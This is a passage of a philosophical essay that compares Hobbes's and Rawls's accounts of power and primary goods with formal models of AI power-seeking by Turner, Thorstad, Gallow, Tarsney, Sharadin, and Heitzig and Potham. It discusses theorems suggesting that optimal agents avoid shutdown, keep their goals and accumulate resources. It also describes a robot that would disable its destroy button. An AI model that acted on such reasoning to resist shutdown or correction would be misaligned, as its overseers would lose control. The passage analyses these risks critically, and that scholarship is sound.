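Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of AI where systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite number of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite number of actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there. A discount rate, written γ (gamma), determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy produces the largest possible total discounted reward.

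The largest total available from a state shows how well an agent could do from there by the standard of one reward function. Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for state s, and V(s) is the highest discounted total the agent can collect starting from s. For each reward function, the formula subtracts R(s) from V(s), because the agent can no longer change where it is. Multiplying by the fraction converts the remainder into an average per step, which stops the figure from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If every later step yields 1 and γ is 0.9, for example, the later steps add up to 9, and multiplying by one ninth brings the figure back to 1. The formula then averages the results over all the reward functions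 that could be drawn.

Most of Hobbes's phrase "present means to obtain some future apparent good" has a counterpart in the definition of POWER. POWER depends on the agent's present state, and the formula counts only future rewards. Whatever the reward function favours counts as good, just as Hobbes calls whatever a person desires good.

Hobbes's definition requires only that a means serve "some" good, whereas POWER is an average over many reward functions. A key that fits one door is power under Hobbes's definition, but it adds little POWER unless what is behind that door is valuable under many of the reward functions. Averaging therefore deals with Hindess's complaint that the means to varied goods must themselves be varied, but it requires a collection of goals to average over, which Hobbes's definition does not.

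The formula also leaves out the agent's abilities, at least in its basic form. Hobbes counts prudence and eloquence as powers, but Turner and colleagues assume that the agent makes the best possible use of every state, so agents in the same state have the same POWER however able they are. Cognitive enhancement is on Bostrom's list, yet an agent that already chooses perfectly would gain nothing from it. Other people appear only as part of the environment. In this model, the risk that followers desert one of Hobbes's great men would be a probability of moving from one state to another.

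### A fork and a junction

In this invented example, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches A and stays there for ever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there for ever. Each place has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

The POWER of A is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. At the junction the agent can choose the best of three draws. The largest of *n* uniform draws is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so the junction's POWER is 3/4. Each of the four lasting outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond the junction. A very patient agent will therefore go right in about three cases out of four.

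For a less patient agent, the reward at the junction also matters. Per step, going left is worth A's reward, and going right is worth (1 − γ) times the junction's reward plus γ times the best reward among B, C and D. Because A's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range equals that number. The chance of going right therefore equals the average value of going right, which is 1/2 + γ/4. It rises from one half, when only the next step matters, towards three quarters as the agent becomes more patient.

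None of these agents wants options. An agent that likes C best goes right because C is there, and it would still go right if B and D disappeared. Hobbes's people, and Ruth in the violin tools example, want flexible means because they do not know what they will want later. In the junction example the agent knows what it wants, and only the observer does not know. An agent can count as seeking power here because most of the places it might want to reach lie in one direction.

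### Counting by rearrangement

The three-in-four figure depends on the distribution the rewards are drawn from. If designers always rewarded A and nothing else, every agent would go left. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on a shutdown state would give even that state the most POWER. They therefore use a count that does not depend on choosing one distribution.

The numbers that a reward function gives to states can be rearranged among those states. Four different numbers can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. A gets the largest number in 6 of these, and B, C or D, which lie beyond the junction, gets it in the other 18. A particular patient agent may prefer A, but three quarters of the rearrangements of its reward function favour going right, whatever the four numbers are.

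Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the main theorems. Suppose the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, once we relabel the states. Then, whatever we believe about the agent's rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those beliefs give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. A second theorem is similar but concerns which of two actions is more likely to be optimal, if the actions lead into separate regions. Turner and colleagues also consider agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. For most reward functions, such agents do best by moving towards larger sets of final states, as in the junction example.

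Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so it offers only one future. If the agent can instead stay in some other state forever, it has an equivalent future available and usually many others as well. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

These theorems are about optimal agents in finite environments that the agents know completely, and no real system is optimal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the work to many decision procedures that people can redirect towards different goals by changing their settings. He remarks that useful training processes can often be redirected in this way. He also shows that as the power at stake grows, more of the settings lead to power-seeking.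 He predicted at the time that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction needs the further premise that the real world resembles the junction, in that more of what agents might want is available after a takeover than without one.

### Human ends and possible goals

Hobbes and Rawls write about human ends, which are alike in many ways. Most people, for example, like warm baths and dislike frostbite. If we swap the values of the two, the resulting goal counts for as much in Turner's theorem as the original, yet most rearrangements of a person's goals would not belong to any human being. Hobbes could ignore people who seek frostbite, since a ruler will meet very few of them, and Rawls wanted principles for citizens rather than for every logically possible mind.

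The number of possible goals also depends on how finely one describes the world. Suppose A comes in ten versions that differ only in the colour of a lamp, and the agent can choose among them after going left. Ten of the 13 lasting outcomes now lie on the left, so most rearrangements favour going left.

Thorstad makes this objection with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers would be able to make agents safe by telling them about it. Anyone who replies that an intelligent agent would regard all the dream states as much the same admits that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

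Turner and colleagues could answer that differences between states of the outside world are more likely to matter. A planet covered in forests differs from one covered in factories in more ways than one imaginary sheep differs from another. This is plausible, but it relies on a view about which differences agents tend to care about, and the count was supposed to let us predict behaviour without such a view.

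The claim that most goals favour power is also hard to apply to trained systems, because training does not pick a goal at random. A goal may be common among the possible ones and still be very unlikely to result from training. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he was lucky to avoid having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He argues that the same applies to an intelligent system with reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

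This is a strong objection to treating a trained goal as a random draw, but training can also go wrong in ways that are not random. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys too, which had been a means to success during training, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Turner's dissertation includes a scenario, which he calls implausibly specific, where AI systems come to value survival and resources in much the same way. A count of possible goals could then underestimate how many trained agents would seek power. These agents, however, would want power for its own sake, like Hobbes's conquerors.

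Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on broader data. He reports that when he asked GPT-4o to imagine curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours. He takes this as evidence that language models understand their instructions better than simple agents do. The refusal shows that the model could recognize what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of how a system would act. As Turner had pointed out, an AI may know what people want and still do something else.

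### What random desires favour

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia and asks which choices her desires are likely to make rational. We can't infer how much she values one possible world from how much she values another, and we have no reason to expect one to satisfy her more than another. If she makes a single choice between two options, each is equally likely to be the better one, whether the options are tea and coffee or calculating digits of π and using humanity's atoms for something else.

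When Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose she can have X for certain, Y for certain, or a coin toss between two other outcomes. The value of the toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme, so the toss is less often the best or the worst option. If the values of all four outcomes come from the same bell curve, she will choose the toss about 30 per cent of the time and each of the certain outcomes about 35 per cent.

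Gallow also finds that Sia will often be more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In his example, she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. She may care about the change itself, so choosing *a* with changed desires counts as a third final world. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. She keeps her desires in two of the three, so she has a two-thirds chance of keeping them.

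She is also more likely to pick an option that leaves her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait to see tomorrow's. If there are five prizes in total and the same assumptions hold, she waits on the first day four times out of five. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that stick to a plan and in agents that reconsider at every step, though for different reasons.

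Gallow finds no general bias towards the means on Bostrom's list, except for keeping one's desires. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because Sia cannot tell beforehand what she will then choose. Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that the option that offers more choices can be the one that puts her survival at risk. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are picked at random, they are more likely to favour pulling the trigger, because more possible plans begin that way. The example is unusual because staying safe ends her choices, whereas agents that stay alive normally have more choices to make. Still, one such case is enough to show that having more choices is not the same as surviving.

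A defender of Bostrom could reply that Gallow's models leave out the important actions, those that make an agent more likely to get whatever it wants, as collecting energy does. Gallow's one-off decisions include no such actions, because each option leads to its own worlds and the values of those worlds are unrelated. Playing chess with plenty of energy and playing it with very little count as different worlds, and Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If an action raised the chance of her favourite outcome, whatever that was, she would have reason to take it given almost any desires.

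Gallow could answer in two ways. First, his multi-stage decisions do contain something similar, since more choices later give Sia more chances to get what she wants, and he does find a bias in those decisions. Second, he argues that acquiring useful things has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one because he would rather have the time. What counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so we can't assume that the drawbacks are small for a superintelligence. If Sia wants a quart of milk delivered as soon as possible, building a power station first would delay it.

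So the dispute is partly about which decisions resemble those real systems will face. Gallow assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she faces, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions.

### When more power is better for any goal

Tarsney (2025) models the kind of action this reply is about in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agents move through a tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

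Tarsney also assumes very little about the agent's goals. They may come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goals in advance, and gives no probability to an agent indifferent to everything. He defines three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is weakly convergent if, whatever the distribution, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the position with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. His results for four kinds of power follow.

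| What the more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other position, and more | Strict |
| All the lotteries of the other position, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

A traveller who can take either the bus or the train has more power in the first sense than one who can take only the bus. In this model, the extra option never makes anyone worse off, but it helps only those who prefer the train, so some goals give no reason to seek more power.

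"Room to spare" means that the stronger position offers every lottery slightly different from those available in the weaker one. Whatever its goal, the agent can then move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may have roughly this effect, since they make an agent more likely to succeed at whatever it attempts. An agent would accept such power if offered it, and would run at least a small risk to get it.

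A position can offer a relabelled copy of another position's options, plus extra ones, and still be no more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's example, the first position leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third. The second position offers two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the second position contains a copy of the first and an extra lottery. But an agent with random preferences is equally likely to choose either position. Agents that prefer the first outcome to the second choose the first position, and agents with the opposite preference choose the second, as they would even without the extra lottery.

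Tarsney uses the first two results to defend some of the claims that Gallow rejects. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could often bring about the same one by doing nothing. Free information never reduces the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, because the agent can ignore what it learns. With some idealization, survival and information are therefore useful for almost any goal.

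Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome, so doing nothing while alive and being dead count as different worlds even if everything else is the same. Two different choices therefore never lead to the same final worlds, and neither can offer everything the other does. Tarsney's first two results require outcomes to be described without including how the agent reached them. They should apply fairly well to a system that cares only about end results, such as how much good chess there is, and less well to one that dislikes taking things from people.

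Gallow also complains that power becomes trivially useful if we define it as an ability to pursue one's ends that has no drawbacks, since even birthday candles are useful if having them has no drawbacks. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary and that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. He also proves that no convergent kind of power can rank every pair of positions. But he thinks the results will be more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that chance tempting unless their prospects were already very good or the drawbacks very large. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

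### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin argues that, even for a single known goal, an action promotes the goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. Promoting a goal seems to mean making it more likely to be achieved, which requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing can't always be that baseline. In one of Sharadin's examples, Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it only by doing nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin finds counterexamples to other fixed baselines too.

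On this account, the claim that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete without a stated alternative. If the alternative is acquiring nothing, the claim is probably true, but it should not frighten anyone unless an AI will often have to choose between everything and nothing. Sharadin compares it to learning that a man named Brett has reason to eat people rather than poison. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, the claim would be frightening, but it is false of many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum does just as well with one dollar as with a million.

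Bostrom's examples are goals without an upper limit, such as calculating digits of π. Sharadin replies that having vast resources might help with such a goal even though trying to get them would not. The attempt may be difficult and fail disastrously, so an agent could do better by seeking fewer resources.

Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. On this view, if someone wants to count grains of sand, acquiring more resources doesn't promote their goal, because it brings the world no closer to one in which they have finished counting. This seems to count against the view more than against Bostrom, since buying flour wouldn't promote the goal of having a cake either. Sharadin notes that defenders of the view usually add that raising the probability of success also promotes a goal, which brings back the question of what baseline to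 measure the increase from.

His argument about comparisons mainly affects the step from the theorems to the claim that agents will seek extreme amounts of power. That step requires showing that the extreme option beats the moderate ones actually available, after accounting for the drawbacks and risks of pursuing it. The theorems themselves are largely unaffected, since Turner and Tarsney already compare one position with another.

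### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad objects to a similar step. He distinguishes two claims, that power is useful and that agents will seek some of it, from a third, that they will seek enough to permanently disempower humanity. POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals. An agent that wanted to save the whales or drink green tea would seek it too, and we can't tell what that means for humanity until we know what achieving those goals involves.

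He thinks the shutdown result most naturally supports a different claim, that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist attempts to switch it off. That would explain why such an AI is hard to stop, but it gives no reason to expect one.

This makes the result sound narrower than it is. If the theorem applies to real systems at all, it also applies to many with harmless goals. A machine that won't let anyone switch it off is a serious problem for its owners even if its goal is harmless. But Thorstad is right that avoiding shutdown need not involve overpowering humanity. A machine might hide a copy of itself, or be useful enough that nobody wants to turn it off. Gallow doubts that getting rid of people would even leave an agent with more choices, since other people tend to force more decisions on us.

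## Whether one can say who has more power or more primary goods

If agents want more of something whatever their goals are, we can predict their choices only when we can tell which option gives them more. This is difficult when an option offers more of one useful thing but less of another.

Suppose three bundles contain different amounts of income and free time. Greta builds boats and needs money for timber, so she weights income at 0.8 and free time at 0.2. Hugo writes poems and reverses the weights.

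| Bundle | Income | Free time | Greta's score | Hugo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Greta and Hugo both prefer A to B, as would anyone who values income and free time. We can predict that choice without knowing anyone's plans. But Greta prefers C to A and Hugo prefers A to C, so knowing that a stranger wants both goods does not tell us whether the stranger will choose A or C.

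Rawls's parties are in much the same position as this observer, since they do not know whether they will be Greta or Hugo. If the two are equally likely, A and C both score 3.0 on average. A very cautious party might choose A, because its worst score is 3.0 and C's is 1.8. But these scores measure how well a person's plan goes, and Rawls wanted the parties to compare primary goods so that they would not have to compare how well plans go.

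Rawls did not list free time as a primary good in 1971, and it appears here only because people often trade it for income. He later considered adding it in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, where he suggested that people who are unwilling to work could count as having a working day's extra leisure, equal in value to the primary goods of the least advantaged. People who surf all day off Malibu would then have to support themselves. Rawls bases this exchange rate on what is fair, not on how much people enjoy their leisure.

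### Rawls's index and the least advantaged

Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities in income, wealth and authority only if they benefit the least advantaged. To identify the least advantaged, he needs a single measure of each person's share of primary goods, which he calls an index.

The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that an index of primary goods would make it easier to compare people. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), he imagines one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs. Rawls can avoid comparing their satisfaction by comparing their incomes. But once there is a second primary good, someone must decide how much each good is worth relative to the other, and Arrow thinks this is as hard in principle as comparing people's satisfaction. He adds that if everything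 could be reduced to a single good, utilitarians could use it too. He grants Rawls one advantage, since finding the worst-off person only requires ranking people, while adding up utilities requires a common unit.

Rawls saw the problem of weighing primary goods against one another, and Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes the passage of *A Theory of Justice* in which he tries to reduce it. Under his principles, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so nobody has to weigh these against money. That leaves authority, income and wealth, which Rawls thinks need weights only when we consider the least advantaged, since people in better positions often have more of each. To find the weights, we imagine being a representative member of the least advantaged group and ask which combination it would be rational to prefer. Rawls admits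 that this relies on intuitive estimates.

The priority of liberty works like alphabetical order. One compares liberties first and looks at income only if the liberties are equal, so no exchange rate between them is needed. Arrow points out that Rawls defends this priority with the empirical claim that people above a certain level of wealth will not give up liberty for more money. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff is harsher. In *The Indexing Problem Part One* (2013), he calls Rawls's discussion "arbitrary in the extreme" and says that Rawls stipulates this priority on very little ground.

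Rawls's other simplification fails if one group in a society has A and another has C. Neither group has more of both goods, so we need the weights to tell which is less advantaged. But Rawls tells us to get the weights from the preferences of the less advantaged group, which we have not yet identified. Even a group with B might not be the least advantaged, since by Hugo's weights B is better than C.

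By 1982 Rawls called the choice of an index "a moral and practical problem", not a matter of accurately measuring some psychological attribute. In *Political Liberalism* he supposes that all citizens' plans require roughly the same kind of primary goods, and says that the problem is known to be insoluble without assumptions of this kind. This is reasonable for a theory of justice, but it gives up much of the original ambition. Wolff quotes Rawls's earlier claim that his theory lets us replace moral judgements with judgements of rational prudence, but a prudent person who does not know her ends cannot choose between A and C without a further assumption.

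### When having more of everything is not enough

One response is to give up exact weights and keep only the comparisons that everyone would accept because they hold under every possible weighting. Amartya Sen called this the intersection approach. Fleurbaey proves that even the seemingly safest of these comparisons, that a person with more of every good is better off, can conflict with respect for people's preferences.

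In his model, an index is a complete and consistent ranking of situations, each consisting of a bundle and the preferences of the person who has it. He considers two requirements:

- Dominance: a person with more of every good is better off than a person with less of every good, whatever the two of them prefer.
- Weak Pareto: if a person prefers one bundle to another, that person is better off with the first.

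Fleurbaey assumes that people's preferences are continuous, favour more of each good, and do not favour extremes over mixtures. He shows that an index can meet both requirements for all bundles only if everyone whose preferences it respects ranks the bundles in the same way. Greta and Hugo rank them differently, and deriving the contradiction takes four steps. The first number in each pair is income and the second is free time.

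| Better off | Worse off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Greta with (5, 1) | Greta with (4, 4) | She prefers it, by 4.2 to 4.0 |
| Greta with (4, 4) | Hugo with (3, 3) | She has more of both |
| Hugo with (3, 3) | Hugo with (6, 2) | He prefers it, by 3.0 to 2.8 |
| Hugo with (6, 2) | Greta with (5, 1) | He has more of both |

If all four are true, Greta with (5, 1) is better off than Greta with (5, 1), which is impossible. Fleurbaey explains that someone can have more of everything than another person and still have a mix that suits them badly, as Hugo does with plenty of money and little time to write.

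This result does not undermine the prediction that Greta and Hugo will each take A over B, because the prediction only requires comparing each person's own options. The result is a problem for Rawls because he wants to compare people with each other.

Other theorists had found similar problems in the 1970s. Plott's *Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1978) reported an impossibility result for the theory. Gibbard's *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* replaced the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, which leaves some pairs of prospects unranked. Later work in social choice theory suggests that the indices that fit Rawls's argument are crude, giving some goods vastly more weight than others.

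The philosopher Richard Arneson put the difficulty as a dilemma. If the index uses the same weights for everyone, society may judge Hugo's life by Greta's idea of a good one. If it uses each person's own weights, it seems to become a measure of satisfaction, which Rawls wanted to avoid. Fleurbaey thinks there is a third possibility. We can choose a reference bundle and ask each person what multiple of it they would find as good as what they have. This uses people's preferences without measuring how satisfied they are.

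For example, suppose the reference bundle is 2 units of income and 1 of free time. Greta finds A as good as about 1.7 times that bundle, and Hugo finds it as good as 2.5 times, so Hugo is better off with A than Greta. But if the reference bundle is 1 unit of each, both find A as good as 3 times the bundle and are equally well off. Who needs help therefore depends on the choice of reference bundle. Fleurbaey wants fairness to guide that choice, for instance by using an equal share of society's resources, so choosing the index is again a moral decision.

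### The same goods in different hands

Even people who want the same things, unlike Greta and Hugo, can get different results from the same goods. Arrow's example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year, at 1973 prices, to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If he and his neighbour have the same income, they are not equally well off in any sense that would matter to him. Rawls could add health to the list of primary goods, but then he would have to weigh it against wealth.

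Sen made this a general objection in his lecture "Equality of What?". He argued that Rawls looks at the goods people have when he should look at what those goods let them do. A person who cannot walk may need much more money than others to get to work. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, such as the ability to move about or to take part in community life.

The objection applies to machines too. A thousand extra processors might greatly improve a chess program that can divide its search among them, but do nothing for one that cannot. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly would get no better with a data centre. We therefore cannot tell which of two machines is more powerful by counting their processors. Turner's POWER also does not reflect the difference between the two chess programs, because it leaves out an agent's abilities.

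### What a price can settle

Hobbes says that other people's demand sets the price of a person's power. A price reduces different things to a single number, whatever their owner wants them for, though Hobbes was not trying to solve the index problem.

Suppose people can buy and sell free time at 2 units of income per unit. A is then worth 9 units of income and C is worth 7. Greta preferred C when she could not trade, but now she should take A and sell one unit of time. That leaves her with 5 units of income and 2 of time, which is as much income as C offers and twice the time. Hugo wants A anyway. If the price of time falls to half a unit of income, C is worth 5.5 and A is worth 4.5, so both should take C. Hugo can then spend 1 unit of income on 2 units of time, which leaves him with 4 units of income and 3 of time. This is better than A.

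In a market like this, we can predict which bundle a stranger will choose without knowing the stranger's plans. This is largely why money is such a good example of an all-purpose means. But the prediction depends on what other people will pay, which can change quickly, as the price of Hobbes's military commander does when a war ends. It also works only for things that people can trade. Rawls does not let citizens sell their basic liberties, and a machine may be unable to buy permission to stay switched on.

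### Choices that no ranking of power covers

Tarsney proves that the difficulty remains even if we ignore differences between people and ask only what a single agent will choose. His example works with three or more outcomes. Suppose a traveller will end up in one of three towns and must choose between two travel agencies. The first lets her rule out one town and then tosses a coin to choose between the other two. The second lets her pick a favourite, then sends her there with probability 3/5 and to each of the other towns with probability 1/5.

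| Traveller | Rule out a town | Boost a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two towns (value 1) and hates one (value 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Likes one town (value 1) and hates two (value 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A traveller who is easy to please chooses the first agent, because she mainly wants to avoid the one bad town. One who is hard to please chooses the second, because she wants the best chance of the one good town. In intermediate cases, the traveller should rule out a town if she prefers her second choice to her worst by more than half as much as she prefers her first choice to her second.

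Tarsney's assumptions about random goals don't determine which kind of traveller is more common. A distribution of goals that satisfies them can make nearly all agents easy to please, or nearly all hard to please. Whichever position we call more powerful, an agent is more likely to choose the other under some permitted distribution. So no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be convergent, even in his weakest sense.

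Tarsney considers a natural measure that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give to that set. Ruling out a town scores about 0.69, and boosting a favourite scores 0.65. The measure ranks the two positions, but it would be misleading for a population of travellers who each love one town. POWER also gives every position a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals. If the values of the three towns are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, for instance, two travellers in three will rule out a town.

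Absolute power avoids this problem. A traveller who can name her town can get everything that either agent offers, so whatever her tastes are, she has no reason to choose an agent instead. Being almost certain of getting whichever town she names is nearly as good, which is why Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power. In a world of many powerful agents, his results will often not rank the available positions.

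Several agents can have absolute power in his sense at the same time. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them can therefore be certain of getting any pizza by suggesting it. Who has more power becomes a pressing question only when they want different things and stop deferring to each other.

Tarsney and Rawls face a similar problem. Without knowing something about an agent's ends, we can rank two of its options only if one offers everything the other does. Rawls fills this gap by supposing that citizens' plans need similar goods. Tarsney thinks we would need to know about the process that gives a class of agents their goals. But Rawls can also settle an exchange rate between goods by asking what is fair, as he does with the surfers, because his index is meant to decide what citizens may claim from one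 another. A forecaster cannot settle it this way, because if she stipulates that ruling out a town gives more power, she will still be wrong about every traveller who chooses the other agent.

### Measuring human power so that machines can protect it

The designer of an AI system can make such stipulations if the measure of power is meant to be the system's aim and not a forecast of its behaviour. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose systems that try to increase people's power and keep it from becoming too unequal. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they revise the measure and derive more of it from explicit axioms. Of the work on AI and power discussed so far, theirs is closest to Rawls's use of primary goods, because they ask how to distribute all-purpose means among people whose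 ends are unknown.

The system estimates, for a wide range of conditions a person might want, the chance that they would bring each one about if they wanted it. It does not try to learn what they actually want. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. The system then squares each chance, which makes reliable means count for more. The base-2 logarithm of the sum of these squares is the person's power in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, because the squares add up to 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes among them, has four chances of one half. Their squares add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits.

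Because the measure depends on what people can achieve, it can take account of Sen's objection. It also implies that extra options can reduce a person's power if they make mistakes more likely. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the robot offers a person about *e*^β − 1 options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. That is about six options if β is 2. Tarsney's agents are never worse off for having another option, but they also never choose one by mistake.

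To combine the power of several people, the 2025 version divides one by each person's effective number of options and adds up the results. The system tries to keep this total low. If two people have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, her fraction rises to 1, and the total is above 1 however many options the other gains. The system therefore has no reason to take away one person's last choice to benefit one other person.

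The system may have a reason to take away one person's choice if doing so benefits two others. With three people who have two options each, the total is 1.5. If one loses her choice and the others rise to eight options each, the total falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. In the 2026 paper, a parameter, ξ, sets how heavily the system penalizes inequality. Gains to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each cannot make up for one person's loss of her choice if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. A ξ of 3 therefore protects her against gains to seven others, and protecting her against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

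As ξ grows, the total depends more and more on whoever has the least power. In 1973 Arrow used the same kind of sum, with utilities in place of options, to show that average utilitarianism approaches the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible when people become extremely averse to risk. He also thought this rule had consequences few would accept, since it could require a society to impoverish nearly everyone to pay for treatment that barely keeps a few people alive. A system with a very high ξ might face a similar objection. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the ground that individuals have certain minimal rights.

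They expect the system to divide resources equally in simple cases and unequally when people need different amounts. Suppose it has 5 units to give to two people. Each unit adds 1 bit of power, except that one of them is a haemophiliac who has to spend her first unit on treatment. The system does best by giving her 3 units and the other person 2, which leaves both with 2 bits. This division would be unequal on an index that counted only income.

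This measure gives every situation a number because its designers decide which goals to count and how finely to distinguish them. Someone who can choose between two houses has 1 bit of power. If the second house's front door can be any of ten colours, and each colour counts as a separate outcome, the same person has about 3.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of goals or level of detail could lead a system into wishful thinking about how much good it is doing. Rawls limits his list to what citizens need as free and equal people, whereas this measure counts almost any condition that a person might want, including the ruin of a neighbour. It discourages the system from helping to ruin the neighbour only because the neighbour would lose power.

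The experimental evidence so far is slight. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a place the person might want to reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person on the grid, the experiment did not test how the system would weigh one person's power against another's.

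Heitzig and Potham also found some less welcome behaviour in their theoretical analysis. A robot that does research to help people might gain more power than they do, if it alone can understand some of the results. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when this would help them coordinate. And if it has both a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. A machine whose only final goal is to give power to people would have much the same reason to protect itself as Omohundro's chess robot.

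## How much power is wanted, and what limits the pursuit

Thorstad uses himself as an example of how other values can limit the pursuit of money. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He may sometimes bend these scruples, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain.

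Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Goal Realization does not by itself establish Goal Pursuit, because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Goal Pursuit does not by itself establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because agents may pursue something only to a limited degree. Most people seek some money, but far fewer seek great power at other people's expense, and very few try to rule the world, partly because most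 people would not enjoy ruling it.

Rawls needs to assume little more than Goal Realization. His parties prefer more primary goods to fewer, but they can get more only by choosing principles that apply to everyone, so nobody gains by robbing anybody else. Hobbes asserts Goal Pursuit of people in general, and he thinks that without a common authority it ends in disaster because nobody succeeds in mastering the others. A person who did would end the war, and Hobbes accepts a conqueror as a lawful sovereign if the conquered submit to save their lives. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, by contrast, concerns the harm that would follow if an agent succeeded.

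Bostrom states Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. He comes close to the catastrophic claim in his conclusion, when he says that an agent with a goal as harmless as calculating π would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources. To support this, he needs to explain why such an agent would not stop at a moderate amount.

### Accumulation without rivals

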